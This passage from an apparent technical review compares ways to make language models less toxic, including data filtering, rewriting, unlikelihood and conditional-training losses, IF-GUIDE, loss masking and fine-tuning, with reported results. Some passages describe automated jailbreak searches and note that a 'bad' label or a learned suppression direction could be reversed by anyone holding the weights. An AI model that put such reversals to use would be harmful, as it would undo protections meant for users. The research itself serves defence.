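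Most developers use methods other than steering to make their models safe, so Li and colleagues also tested two common kinds of training. The 4chan text helped supervised fine-tuning on instruction data only a little, with *ToxiGen* toxicity of 37.6 for the 10% model and 39.3 for the clean one. It helped direct preference optimisation (DPO) much more. DPO lowered the 10% model's toxicity to 27.5 on *ToxiGen* and 13.0 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, while the clean model stayed at 38.9 and 29.7. The DPO result is perhaps the most useful in the paper, because DPO changes the weights and developers already use it.

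The toxic text may also have helped a little against deliberate attacks. With strong steering, an automated search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 10% model and 46% against the clean model. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both.

Experiments on one small model are too little evidence for the paper's claim of a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. The 4chan posts also differ from C4 in slang, subject and format, so some of the benefit may come from variety rather than toxicity. The experiment suggests that removing nearly all toxic text may be a mistake, but C4 is unusually clean, and an unfiltered web collection might already contain enough toxic text.

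### Why filtering may work for knowledge but not for toxicity

O'Brien and colleagues judged filtering much more favourably, but they removed text related to biological weapons rather than toxic text. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models knew much less about biological weapons than the unfiltered one and did as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

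Filtering out toxic and generally harmful text has not had such durable effects. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Several examples of bad behaviour in the prompt could also make the filtered models misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues add that, in experiments by Maini's team and Li's, models with filtered data and safety fine-tuning were sometimes easier to attack than models with safety fine-tuning alone.

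They suggest this is because knowledge and propensities come from different kinds of text. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a model that never reads them cannot work it out. Being insulting is a propensity, a tendency to behave in some way, and requires no precise knowledge, since a model can put an insult together from ordinary words it learned elsewhere. On this view, a model may even need to learn what toxic language is before further training can teach it to avoid it, as Li and colleagues argue.

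O'Brien and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and their comparison cannot settle it because their models were larger than the *Safety Pretraining* ones and the training data and attacks also differed. Still, the explanation fits other results. Even with the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried, the model had a TP of 0.41 on toxic prompts. A toxic prompt supplies the tone and often the vocabulary, so the model only has to continue in the same way. Similarly, the biology models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

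### Rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

Maini and colleagues wanted their model to learn about harmful subjects without learning to imitate harmful text. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, rewrite harmful web pages in 12 formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and explain why the content is harmful. This produced 100 billion tokens of training text. One page, which showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. But rewriting can lose facts. The conversation opens by dating the postcard only to "a long time ago", while the original page gave a year and a town.

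For SafeLM's pretraining, the most harmful texts were turned into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and those dialogues were then turned into articles with a moral lesson. Harmful passages were also given a warning tag. Attacks on the finished model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model with standard pretraining. SafeLM did as well as the standard model on standard tests but refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The drop in successful attacks came from all these measures together, so the effect of the rewriting alone can't be separated out. The attacks also included requests for help with things like fraud and hacking, not only abusive language.

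Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic text and try to preserve its meaning. Their procedure, HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification), starts by prompting a language model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite a hateful text in acceptable terms. Because the model may copy some of the abuse, SoCD (Soft Contrastive Decoding) adjusts the model's logits at each token, using a second, smaller model that Shao and colleagues trained on hate speech.

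1. It measures the distance δ between the two models' probabilities for the next token and converts this into a strength between 0 and 1, α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)). A distance of 0.1 gives a strength of 0.09, and a distance of 1 gives 0.41.
2. It finds the tokens that the hateful model favours most compared with the rewriting model. The strength also determines how many it selects, from 10 up to half the vocabulary.
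3. It lowers each selected token's logit in the rewriting model by α times the size of its logit in the hateful model. With a strength of 0.41, a token with logits of 2 and 5 in the two models would drop from 2 to −0.05.

Ordinary contrastive decoding, an older method, also compares two models but rules out every token that the main model considers much less likely than its first choice. Shao and colleagues found that its rewrites often drifted from the original meaning. SoCD leaves all the tokens it did not select unchanged. HSPD uses SoCD to produce 18 versions of each text and keeps the one with the best average of two scores, one for low toxicity according to Detoxify and one for similarity in meaning to the original.

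To test the result, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on 640 of the rewritten texts. GPT-2 XL's TP on *ToxiGen* prompts fell from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best rival method lowered it only to 0.42. For Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, TP fell from 0.55 to 0.20. GPT-2 XL's TP also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on prompts about disability, which the rewritten texts did not cover.

These are large reductions from very little data, but the experiments tested only fine-tuning. The paper also recommends HSPD for pretraining data, without showing what happens when a model is trained from the start on billions of rewritten tokens. Producing 18 versions of every toxic passage would also take a lot of computation at that scale. The paper used Detoxify both to choose the rewritten texts and to score the models, so the scores may understate the models' toxicity. It is also unclear whether SoCD is better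 than ordinary contrastive decoding. SoCD gave a lower TP with Falcon-7B (0.13 against 0.20) but a slightly higher one with Llama 2 7B (0.16 against 0.15).

The fine-tuned models also wrote less varied and somewhat shorter text. The variety of word pairs in GPT-2 XL's continuations fell by about half, and their average length fell from 17.9 to 16.4 tokens. The share with 10 tokens or fewer, including empty ones, rose from 4.6% to 9.1%. This change in length is too small to account for a two-thirds drop in TP, although shorter text does have less room for an insult. MMLU accuracy dropped by 1 to 4 percentage points in the four models of the main comparison.

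Hateful text is often toxic because of its meaning, which is harder to fix by rewriting. In one published example, an obscene complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which is harmless because it reverses the meaning. In another, HSPD replaced a slur for Jews but kept the claim, giving "the Jews have taken control". A model trained on that sentence could still learn the conspiracy theory, and a word list would no longer catch the sentence.

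## Pretraining losses that penalise or label toxic text

Filtering and rewriting change the training text. Developers can also keep the text and change the loss, so that the model learns from an abusive page without learning to copy the abuse. They can penalise the toxic tokens, label the toxic sentences, give those sentences less weight, or leave the toxic tokens out of the loss. Most of these methods rely on a classifier to find the toxic text, and its mistakes affect some methods far more than others.

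### Two penalties

The best-known penalty is the unlikelihood loss. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed it to stop models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always chose the most probable token, 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each unwanted token, they added this term to the loss:

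−α log(1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability for the token and α is the weight of the penalty. The term is zero when p is zero and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Welleck and colleagues applied the penalty to earlier tokens that the model might repeat, and kept the standard loss for the token that came next. In work on toxicity, the unwanted token is usually the next token in the training text, so the penalty replaces the standard loss at that position.

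A simpler penalty reverses the standard loss. Since that loss is −log p, a developer can use +λ log p for toxic tokens, where λ is again a weight. Both penalties fall as p falls, but they push on the token's logit with very different strength. Under softmax, a small increase in a token's logit raises its probability by p(1 − p) times as much. The slope of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the slope of log p is 1/p. Multiplying gives the push on the logit per unit of weight:

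- Unlikelihood: p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p
- Direct penalty: p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

| Probability of the toxic token | Push from unlikelihood | Push from the direct penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Unlikelihood therefore pushes hard against an insult the model is likely to write and barely against one it would rarely write. This protects the rest of the model, because the penalty barely changes the weights once insults are rare. It also makes the penalty easy to cancel. At p = 0.01, one insult the classifier missed pushes the logit up by 0.99 under the standard loss, while each insult it caught pushes the logit down by only 0.01, so one miss cancels 99 catches.

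The direct penalty has the opposite weakness, because it pushes hardest when the token is already unlikely, and log p has no lower limit. Reducing an insult's probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by 6.9, as much as reducing it from 0.5 to 0.0005, though only the second change would matter to readers. Because all tokens share the model's weights, making an insult ever less likely can damage the prediction of harmless words.

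The difference is largest for words with both harmful and harmless uses. Suppose "stupid" follows a certain opening on 5 pages in 100, and the classifier flags 3 of those 5. With enough data, standard training would give the word a probability of 5%. Unlikelihood with α = 1 would settle at 2%, the share of pages where the word appears unflagged. The direct penalty with λ = 1 would keep driving the probability towards zero, because the flagged uses outnumber the unflagged ones. If the classifier flagged only 2 of the 5, the direct penalty would settle at about 1%, a third of the 3% left unflagged.

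### Labels and weights

Korbak and colleagues made the first broad comparison of pretraining losses that penalise or label toxic text. They trained small models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, using the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 124 million weights. They scored every sentence of the training text with Detoxify, then compared the standard loss with five alternatives. One alternative was filtering, for which they repeated the remaining documents to reach the same number of tokens.

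Conditional training, the method they recommended, keeps all the training text. It puts a special token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence, depending on its score, and then applies the standard loss. To generate text, the program starts with the "good" label and prevents further labels by setting the probability of both to zero.

The label lets the model learn two sets of probabilities instead of one. Suppose web writers follow an opening with an insult 4% of the time, and 10% of the sentences that follow it, including all the insulting ones, are labelled "bad". The model can give the insult a probability of 40% after "bad" and close to zero after "good". Both predictions are accurate for the labelled text, so the loss never rewards the model for predicting badly, whereas a penalty does. Earlier researchers had labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that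 labelling sentences worked substantially better.

Their unlikelihood model used the standard loss for sentences below a cut-off and the unlikelihood loss, with α = 1, for every token of the sentences above it. The last two methods come from reinforcement learning and change how much each sentence counts. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a sentence's standard loss by

exp(R / β)

where R is the toxicity score with a minus sign and β controls how much the score matters. In the toxicity experiments β was 1, so a perfectly harmless sentence had a weight of 1 and the most toxic possible sentence a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37. The model was thus still learning to copy the worst abuse, only about a third as strongly. Advantage-weighted regression subtracts from R the score that the model itself predicts at that point. In a long exchange of insults the model would expect another insult, so the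 difference would be close to zero and the next insult would count almost fully.

### What the comparison found

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaged the texts' Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 for standard training and 0.0011 for conditional training, about 13 times lower. These are averages over all texts, so they are not comparable with expected maximum toxicity (EMT). Detoxify was also used to label the training text. The scores of the conditional and filtered models were still falling when training ended.

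Conditional training also reduced ability the least. Its accuracy on LAMBADA was slightly above that of standard training, and when every model was fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it came closest to the standard model. Its output was somewhat less varied. Filtering was the second-best method for toxicity. The two weighted losses lowered toxicity only slightly and reduced ability considerably. Their small effect on toxicity is unsurprising because their weights are always positive, so they never train the model to make a toxic token less likely.

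Unlikelihood reduced toxicity a lot but left the model with very low accuracy on LAMBADA. A likely reason is that Korbak and colleagues penalised every sentence with a Detoxify score above 0.00078. Researchers usually call a text toxic at 0.5, so many harmless sentences must have been penalised. The cut-off for conditional training was even lower, at 0.00056, but the model still learns to write from a harmless sentence labelled "bad". An overcautious classifier therefore does much less damage when it is used to label text than when it is used to penalise it.

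Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method, ahead of conditional training, when Korbak and colleagues had another language model, InstructGPT, search for prompts that would draw out offensive replies. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT was given four of the more successful prompts so far and wrote 20 new ones. The best prompts found against the standard model drew replies with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. One of the best prompts against the unlikelihood model was the single letter "B", which suggests that the search had found nothing useful.

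The unlikelihood model also did unusually well on a fixed set of difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, so its good result was not an accident of the search. But a model that is bad at using a passage to predict its last word may also be bad at continuing an insulting prompt in the same tone, and the experiment cannot distinguish this weakness from real robustness. The toxicity of the other models, including the conditional one, kept rising through all ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

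#### Training with feedback from the start or at the end

Korbak and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should use feedback throughout pretraining instead of first teaching a model to write toxic text and then trying to undo it. To test this, they trained models with the standard loss on 50% or 90% of the data, then fine-tuned them with each alternative loss on the rest, about 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. None became as harmless as the model that used conditional training from the start. The gap was larger when fine-tuning was shorter, and the fine-tuned models were also easier to attack.

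The paper gives exact figures for a parallel experiment on leaking personal information, where lower scores are also better. The score was 0.0013 with conditional training from the start, 0.0018 when it began halfway, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth of training. Toxicity showed the same pattern.

The result may not carry over to current models. Fine-tuning with labels adds two tokens that the model has never seen, and toxicity and ability both got worse for the first 100 million tokens after the switch, almost a third of the shorter run. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use. Korbak and colleagues tried it but excluded it because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Finally, the model had 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

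Korbak and colleagues point to PaLM 2, a larger Google model from 2023, which obtained good results on toxicity with similar labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data. The *Safety Pretraining* project uses warning tags to apply the same idea to harmful text in general. Research on the method continues as "conditional pretraining", for instance in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

Labels teach a conditional model to write toxic text well when the "bad" label comes first, and better training would make this weakness worse. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the label, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can put the label back.

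### Finding the tokens that teach toxicity

A sentence that looks toxic does not necessarily make a model trained on it toxic. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson and colleagues therefore try to measure how each training token affects the model's later behaviour. They use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how its output would change if one training example counted slightly more. Their procedure has four steps.

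1. They take prompts and continuations from *RealToxicityPrompts* and sort them with Detoxify into about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 harmless examples. For each one they compute a gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights would most increase the continuation's log-probability. The averages are g(toxic) and g(safe).
2. They give every training token a score, S = −(g(toxic) − g(safe))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L. Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that token, and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Extra training on the token would move the weights by roughly −H⁻¹∇L, so S estimates how far that move would favour toxic continuations over harmless ones.
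3. They treat the top 1% of tokens as candidates and rank the documents by how many candidates they contain and how high those score. Going down the ranking, they select the candidates and one token on either side of each, until they have 2% of all training tokens.
4. They train the model with the standard loss on the other 98% and the direct penalty on the selected tokens: L = −Σ log p(x(i)) over unselected tokens + λ Σ log p(x(i)) over selected tokens, with λ = 1.

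Subtracting g(safe) in the second step matters because words like "the" make any text more likely, toxic or not. The method hardly worked when it skipped this subtraction and used whole documents instead of tokens. Removing the most influential 10% of documents and retraining a small model lowered its toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents lowered it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21%.

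The calculation is slow, even though Coalson and colleagues approximate H. Scoring a billion tokens with a model of a billion weights would take 145 hours on one H100, a chip for AI training. With a model of 160 million weights and some shortcuts, it takes 7.5 hours, and the small model's scores worked about as well for training the larger ones. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not yet practical for commercial models that train on trillions of tokens.

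#### Results

They trained models of up to a billion weights on a billion tokens of web pages from OpenWebText, passing over the data four times. The table gives the EMT and toxicity probability (TP) of Pythia-1B, an open research model, on a mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts, along with its perplexity and LAMBADA accuracy. Reward-augmented decoding does not change the model's weights but uses a second model to steer the choice of each token, so it has no comparable perplexity.

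| Treatment of Pythia-1B | EMT | TP | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.591 | 18.74 | 0.509 |
| Word-list filtering | 0.458 | 0.448 | 18.48 | 0.498 |
| Filtering with Detoxify | 0.375 | 0.357 | 18.58 | 0.491 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.437 | 0.433 | 19.14 | 0.544 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 0.162 | 0.138 | – | 0.522 |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.118 | 0.065 | 22.22 | 0.464 |
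| IF-GUIDE and DPO | 0.097 | 0.048 | 22.59 | 0.458 |
| IF-GUIDE and reward-augmented decoding | 0.038 | 0.020 | – | 0.474 |

IF-GUIDE had the lowest toxicity of any single method. Its lead over reward-augmented decoding came from the toxic prompts, where its EMT was 0.160 against 0.275. On the non-toxic prompts it was slightly worse, at 0.076 against 0.048. On the neutral Wikipedia openings in *BOLD*, its EMT of 0.094 was about the same as DPO's 0.095, and both were higher than reward-augmented decoding's 0.034. With ToxiGen-RoBERTa as the grader, IF-GUIDE still had a lower EMT than reward-augmented decoding, but only by 0.041 (0.245 against 0.286).

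Tests on Pythia-410M isolated the effect of the penalty. With λ = 0, which ignores the selected tokens, the EMT was 0.30, already lower than the 0.356 from filtering with Detoxify. Raising λ to 1 reduced the EMT to 0.14. Above 1, training became unstable, the models repeated tokens endlessly, and the EMT exceeded 0.80. This instability is a known risk of a penalty with no lower limit.

The results were almost as sensitive to other settings. Selecting 2.5% of tokens instead of 2% raised perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3. When Coalson and colleagues selected no neighbouring tokens, TP was 0.43. It fell to 0.09 with one neighbour on each side but rose to 0.45 with two, probably because the penalty then covered too much harmless text. A developer would have to find good values for a new model and dataset by trial and error, training a model each time.

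#### Is the loss of fluency acceptable?

Coalson and colleagues consider the loss of performance acceptable, because the changes in perplexity and accuracy are within the range that earlier papers reported. They also expect the loss to shrink when models train on more data. There is reason for caution, though, because perplexity rose more in the larger models. IF-GUIDE raised it by 0.9 for the model with 160 million weights, 1.1 for the one with 410 million, 3.5 for Pythia-1B and 5.2 for Llama-3.2-1B. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have been more fragile because they had so little training data, but they did not test this by training on more.

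The untreated Pythia-410M had a perplexity of 20.80 and a LAMBADA accuracy of 0.476, both better than Pythia-1B with IF-GUIDE. The treatment therefore removed more than the whole advantage the larger model had from over twice as many weights. Llama-3.2-1B lost even more, as its accuracy with IF-GUIDE was 0.445, below the 0.450 of the untreated model with 160 million weights. A developer who has paid for a larger model is unlikely to accept such losses.

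The fine-tuning version of IF-GUIDE is much easier to recommend. Coalson and colleagues used the IF-GUIDE loss to train normally pretrained models on up to 800 million more tokens. EMT fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, compared with 4.2 to 5.5 in pretraining. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. About 400 million tokens were enough for a large reduction. For Pythia-2.8B, a published model trained on the Pile, this was 0.13% of the original training computation. Pythia-2.8B also had the largest reduction of all.

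This result seems to conflict with Korbak and colleagues' conclusion that feedback works much better when used from the start of pretraining, but the two experiments use different losses, data and measures, so neither refutes the other. One possible explanation is that the direct penalty keeps strongly lowering the probability of tokens that are already unlikely, so it can change a finished model quickly, whereas labels are new to the model and take time to learn. Whatever the explanation, a developer using this penalty gives up little by waiting until pretraining is over, and keeps a more fluent model.

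#### Whether the toxicity is gone or only suppressed

Coalson and colleagues argue that their IF-GUIDE models never learn toxic concepts. To test this, they decoded each layer's token predictions in Pythia-1B, using 426 prompts where the untreated model would write a toxic word. In the untreated and DPO models, toxic words became probable from about layer 10 onwards, and DPO lowered their final probability only from 0.16 to 0.13. In the IF-GUIDE model, their average probability did not exceed 0.004 in any layer.

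Another of their tests suggests the opposite. They computed the difference between the model's average activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the model was writing. Adding it to the IF-GUIDE model had no effect, but subtracting it raised both EMT and TP to 1.0, higher than they ever got from the untreated model. They conclude that the model has learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. If so, someone with access to the weights could reverse the suppression. But the altered model may just have been producing nonsense that Detoxify flags as toxic.

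The IF-GUIDE paper also tests an automated attack on Pythia-410M, which searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt so that the model writes a particular toxic text. The attack succeeded 39 to 43% of the time against the untreated and DPO models and 22% of the time against the IF-GUIDE model. This is a useful improvement, but the test used only 100 prompts.

### Leaving toxic tokens out of the loss

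A masked loss sets the loss at a toxic token to zero, as IF-GUIDE does when λ = 0, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model for predicting that token. The token stays in the text, so the model still reads it when predicting later words, which it could not do if the token were deleted. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, hoped that this would produce models that recognise toxic language without writing it. For example, to predict a moderator's calm reply to an insult, a model has to make some sense of the insult.

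In a passage that the model sees often enough, masking should lead to nearly the same probabilities as unlikelihood. In the example with "stupid", leaving out the 3 flagged uses means that the word follows on 2 of the remaining 97 pages, or 2.1%, compared with 2% for unlikelihood. The methods differ more in passages that the model has rarely seen. Unlikelihood directly lowers the probability of a toxic token wherever the classifier flags one. Masking lowers it only indirectly, when the model learns that some harmless word comes next, so it depends more on how the model generalises. However, if the classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence, masking only keeps the model from learning from it, whereas unlikelihood trains the model against it.

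#### The experiment on OLMo

Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, an open model, shortly before the end of its pretraining and continued training it for about 4 billion tokens. They replaced roughly 5% of these with Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter of Dolma, the model's training dataset. A classifier labelled the posts sentence by sentence, marking 97 million tokens as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. The masked version ignored the loss on both the possibly and definitely toxic tokens. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones had slightly harmed the model.

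To measure recognition, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activations to separate toxic from harmless comments. Both versions recognised toxicity better than the original model and better than a model trained on the same posts with the standard loss. They also produced much less toxic text than the standard-loss model. A model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences was no better at recognising toxicity than the original, so the benefit did not come from learning how people write on Reddit. The advantages remained after a short round of instruction training.

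The original model still wrote the least toxic text, so masking did not prevent all of the increase in toxicity from adding the posts. The test was also lenient, because Wang and colleagues had each model write only its most probable continuation for 2,000 prompts, while the standard procedure samples 25 continuations per prompt. Their test would usually miss an insult that a model would write one time in ten.

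Perplexity on harmless Reddit posts shows what the penalty costs:

| Training on the Reddit posts | Perplexity on harmless posts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | 17.19 |
| Everything, standard loss | 17.41 |
| Masked loss | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

The unlikelihood model was worse at predicting harmless posts than the model trained to imitate everything. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed it away from Reddit's style in general, even in harmless posts. On ordinary text from Dolma, all the retrained models were practically equal, at 10.82 or 10.83. In a smaller experiment, they increased the toxic posts from 20 million to 320 million tokens. This made the masked model better at recognising toxicity, while its own toxicity rose much more slowly than under the standard loss.

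The effect of masking is easier to see in a second task, where there is no dispute about which tokens are unwanted. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The resulting model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after standard fine-tuning, and usually wrote "he" or "she" instead. It got 20.8% of the answers completely right, compared with 28.2% after standard fine-tuning. Unlikelihood training, which penalises the names, lowered their use further, to 1.5%. Masking was nearly as effective at preventing unwanted tokens, though a name is a much simpler target than an insult.

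Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model from scratch this way. They started from OLMo, which had already learned from text with little toxicity, so their results show the effect of adding some toxic text late in training and are weaker evidence about training on an unfiltered collection.

#### Larger tests and newer variants

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did train models from scratch, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, but they targeted medical knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with two treatments of individual medical tokens. One masked the loss on those tokens, and the other also replaced each token with a placeholder so that the model could not read it. The token-level treatments worked better than removing documents, because the models kept more of their biology knowledge for the same loss of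 medical knowledge.

The effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed documents instead, the factor was about 30. This is encouraging for methods that act on tokens, but the 7,000-fold figure is for placeholders, and Rathi and Radford warn that a masked loss may let a model learn something about the hidden subject from context. Toxicity may also behave differently from medical knowledge if, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, it depends on a model's propensities rather than on what it knows.

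Two other studies examine masking when the model can still read the masked tokens. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) replaced some training tokens with wrong ones and then tried to limit the damage. When the replacements were predictable, masking the loss on them undid none of the damage, because the model still read them when predicting the words that followed. Marking them as unreliable in the model's input undid about 40%. Masking should work better against toxicity, because wrong words do harm mainly by confusing later predictions, whereas the main worry about toxic words is that a model will copy them. *Surprise Masking* (2026) applies a masked loss to private data and warns that the observed reduction in risk is not a formal guarantee.

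*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) combines labels with masking in a model with 120 billion weights. It marks unwanted training text with an invented token, much as conditional training does, but masks the loss on the token itself. The model therefore learns what the token means for the text around it without learning to write it. Korbak and colleagues instead trained their model to predict the labels as well as the text, and then had to block the labels during generation.

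To test whether this matters, the researchers trained a second model that was identical except that it had no mask. The two models behaved equally well until both were fine-tuned on risky advice, after which the masked model was much safer and also slightly more capable. The researchers studied harmful behaviour in general rather than toxic language, and they do not explain why the mask makes such a difference.

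## Fine-tuning on clean text, safe replies and preference pairs

Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained, so they can't choose its pretraining data or loss, but they can fine-tune it. Korbak and colleagues got less toxic models when they used feedback from the start of pretraining than when they introduced it during fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning takes far less computation, and a developer can repeat it whenever a policy changes. The three common procedures train on clean text, safe replies or preference pairs, and they treat toxic text differently.

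| Procedure | Data | Toxic text in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training on clean text | Non-toxic documents | None |
| Supervised training on safe replies | Requests, many of them harmful, each with an acceptable reply | None, though the requests may contain some |
| Preference training | Prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply | The rejected reply, which training makes less likely relative to the preferred one |

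### Continued training on clean text

Domain-adaptive training continues training a model on a small collection of non-toxic text, using the standard pretraining loss. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and the least toxic 2% of a web collection, about 150,000 documents. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues had the model generate its own clean text instead. Their procedure, SGEAT (Self-Generation Enabled domain-Adaptive Training), has four steps.

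1. They choose prompts that tend to produce harmless text. In the best version, the model first writes documents without a prompt, and the opening halves of the least toxic ones become the prompts.
2. The model writes 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens.
3. Perspective scores the documents, and the researchers keep the less toxic half.
4. They train the model on these 50,000 documents, usually passing over them three times.

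The researchers applied SGEAT and the older web-text method to five models with 126 million to 530 billion weights. The table gives the toxicity probability (TP) on all prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* and perplexity on held-out pretraining text.

| Weights | TP, untreated | TP, clean web text | TP, SGEAT | Perplexity, untreated | Perplexity, clean web text | Perplexity, SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
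| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 |

The untreated models were about equally toxic at every size. They all had the same pretraining data, so Wang and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes from the data, not model size. But the larger models were harder to treat. SGEAT lowered TP by 27 percentage points in the smallest model and raised its perplexity by 10%. In the largest model, it lowered TP by 16 points and raised perplexity by 25%. After treatment, the largest model had the same perplexity as an untreated model with a sixty-fourth of its weights. But its average accuracy on nine language tasks fell only from 64.6% to 62.6%, still above that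 smaller model's 60.0%.

Training the largest model for five passes over the data instead of three lowered TP to 39% but raised perplexity to 9.63 and reduced accuracy to 58.8%. Doubling the amount of generated text worked better, giving a TP of 41% and a perplexity of 7.92. The best option for this model was to train only adapters, small extra layers inserted into the network, and leave the original weights unchanged. This also gave a TP of 41%, with a perplexity of 7.22.

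SGEAT produced less toxic models than clean web text did, with a third as many documents, but its perplexity was higher at every model size. The table therefore doesn't show which method offers the better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. The researchers also tracked both measures while training the largest model. After one pass through the data, SGEAT gave much lower toxicity than clean web text at the same perplexity.

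Training a model on a fair sample of its own writing should hardly change it, because the sample already has the frequencies that the model predicts. If a filter first removes the more toxic half, the main thing left to learn is the difference the filter made, which may be why a model's own text works so well. Web documents also differ from the model's writing in subject and style, so some of the training goes into learning those differences. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that generated text concentrates on what the model is likely to write. Their generated text also contains fewer rare words, because they sampled only from the most probable tokens, and this may explain part of the rise in perplexity.

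Fine-tuning on text that people have judged harmless does not necessarily make a model less toxic. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on comments that Jigsaw's raters had labelled non-toxic, its TP rose from 59% to 61%. They suspect that these comments were still more toxic on average than the generated documents.

Perspective both selected the training text and scored the models, but 187 people also rated 5,700 continuations, 300 from each of 19 models. The models' average human ratings and Perspective scores correlated at 0.97. This is strong evidence for the ranking of the methods, though not for the score of any single text.

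#### Why the training never acts on toxic text directly

The loss in fine-tuning on clean text is a sum over the tokens of clean documents. It has no term for toxic sentences, so their probability can fall only as a side effect of making other text more likely.

Suppose that after an opening in a clean document, the model gives the document's next word a probability of 0.30 and an insult 0.04. Training raises the logit of the document's word in proportion to 0.70 and lowers the insult's in proportion to 0.04, as strongly as the unlikelihood loss would at this position. But this happens only because the opening occurs in the clean data. Openings likely to lead to abuse are rare there, since the filter removed most of the documents that contained them. A model could in principle reach the lowest possible loss on clean text and still continue every hostile opening as it did before.

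Models generalise only partly from clean openings to hostile ones. SGEAT lowered the TP of the 1.3-billion-weight model from 51% to 26% on non-toxic prompts, and from 90% to 77% on toxic ones. Part of this gap arises because a TP near 100% is slow to fall, but expected maximum toxicity (EMT) also fell more on non-toxic prompts (from 0.52 to 0.37) than on toxic ones (from 0.78 to 0.68).

*UniDetox* (2025) uses GPT-2 XL to create detoxifying text, then fine-tunes OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B on it, with the same text and settings for each. This reduced toxicity in all three models more than the rival methods did. However, ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL also made them less toxic, so some of the benefit probably comes from fine-tuning on any fairly harmless text rather than from the special way of creating it.

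### Supervised training on safe replies

Chat models need a different kind of example, because developers want them to respond properly to hostile requests as well as write clean documents. In supervised safety fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with acceptable replies and learns to predict the replies with the standard loss. This partly makes up for what clean text lacks, because the training now acts at the point where an insult might begin. If the request is "Write something cruel about my classmate", raising the probability of a polite refusal lowers the combined probability of all other replies, although the loss has no term for the insulting reply itself.

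#### Who writes the replies

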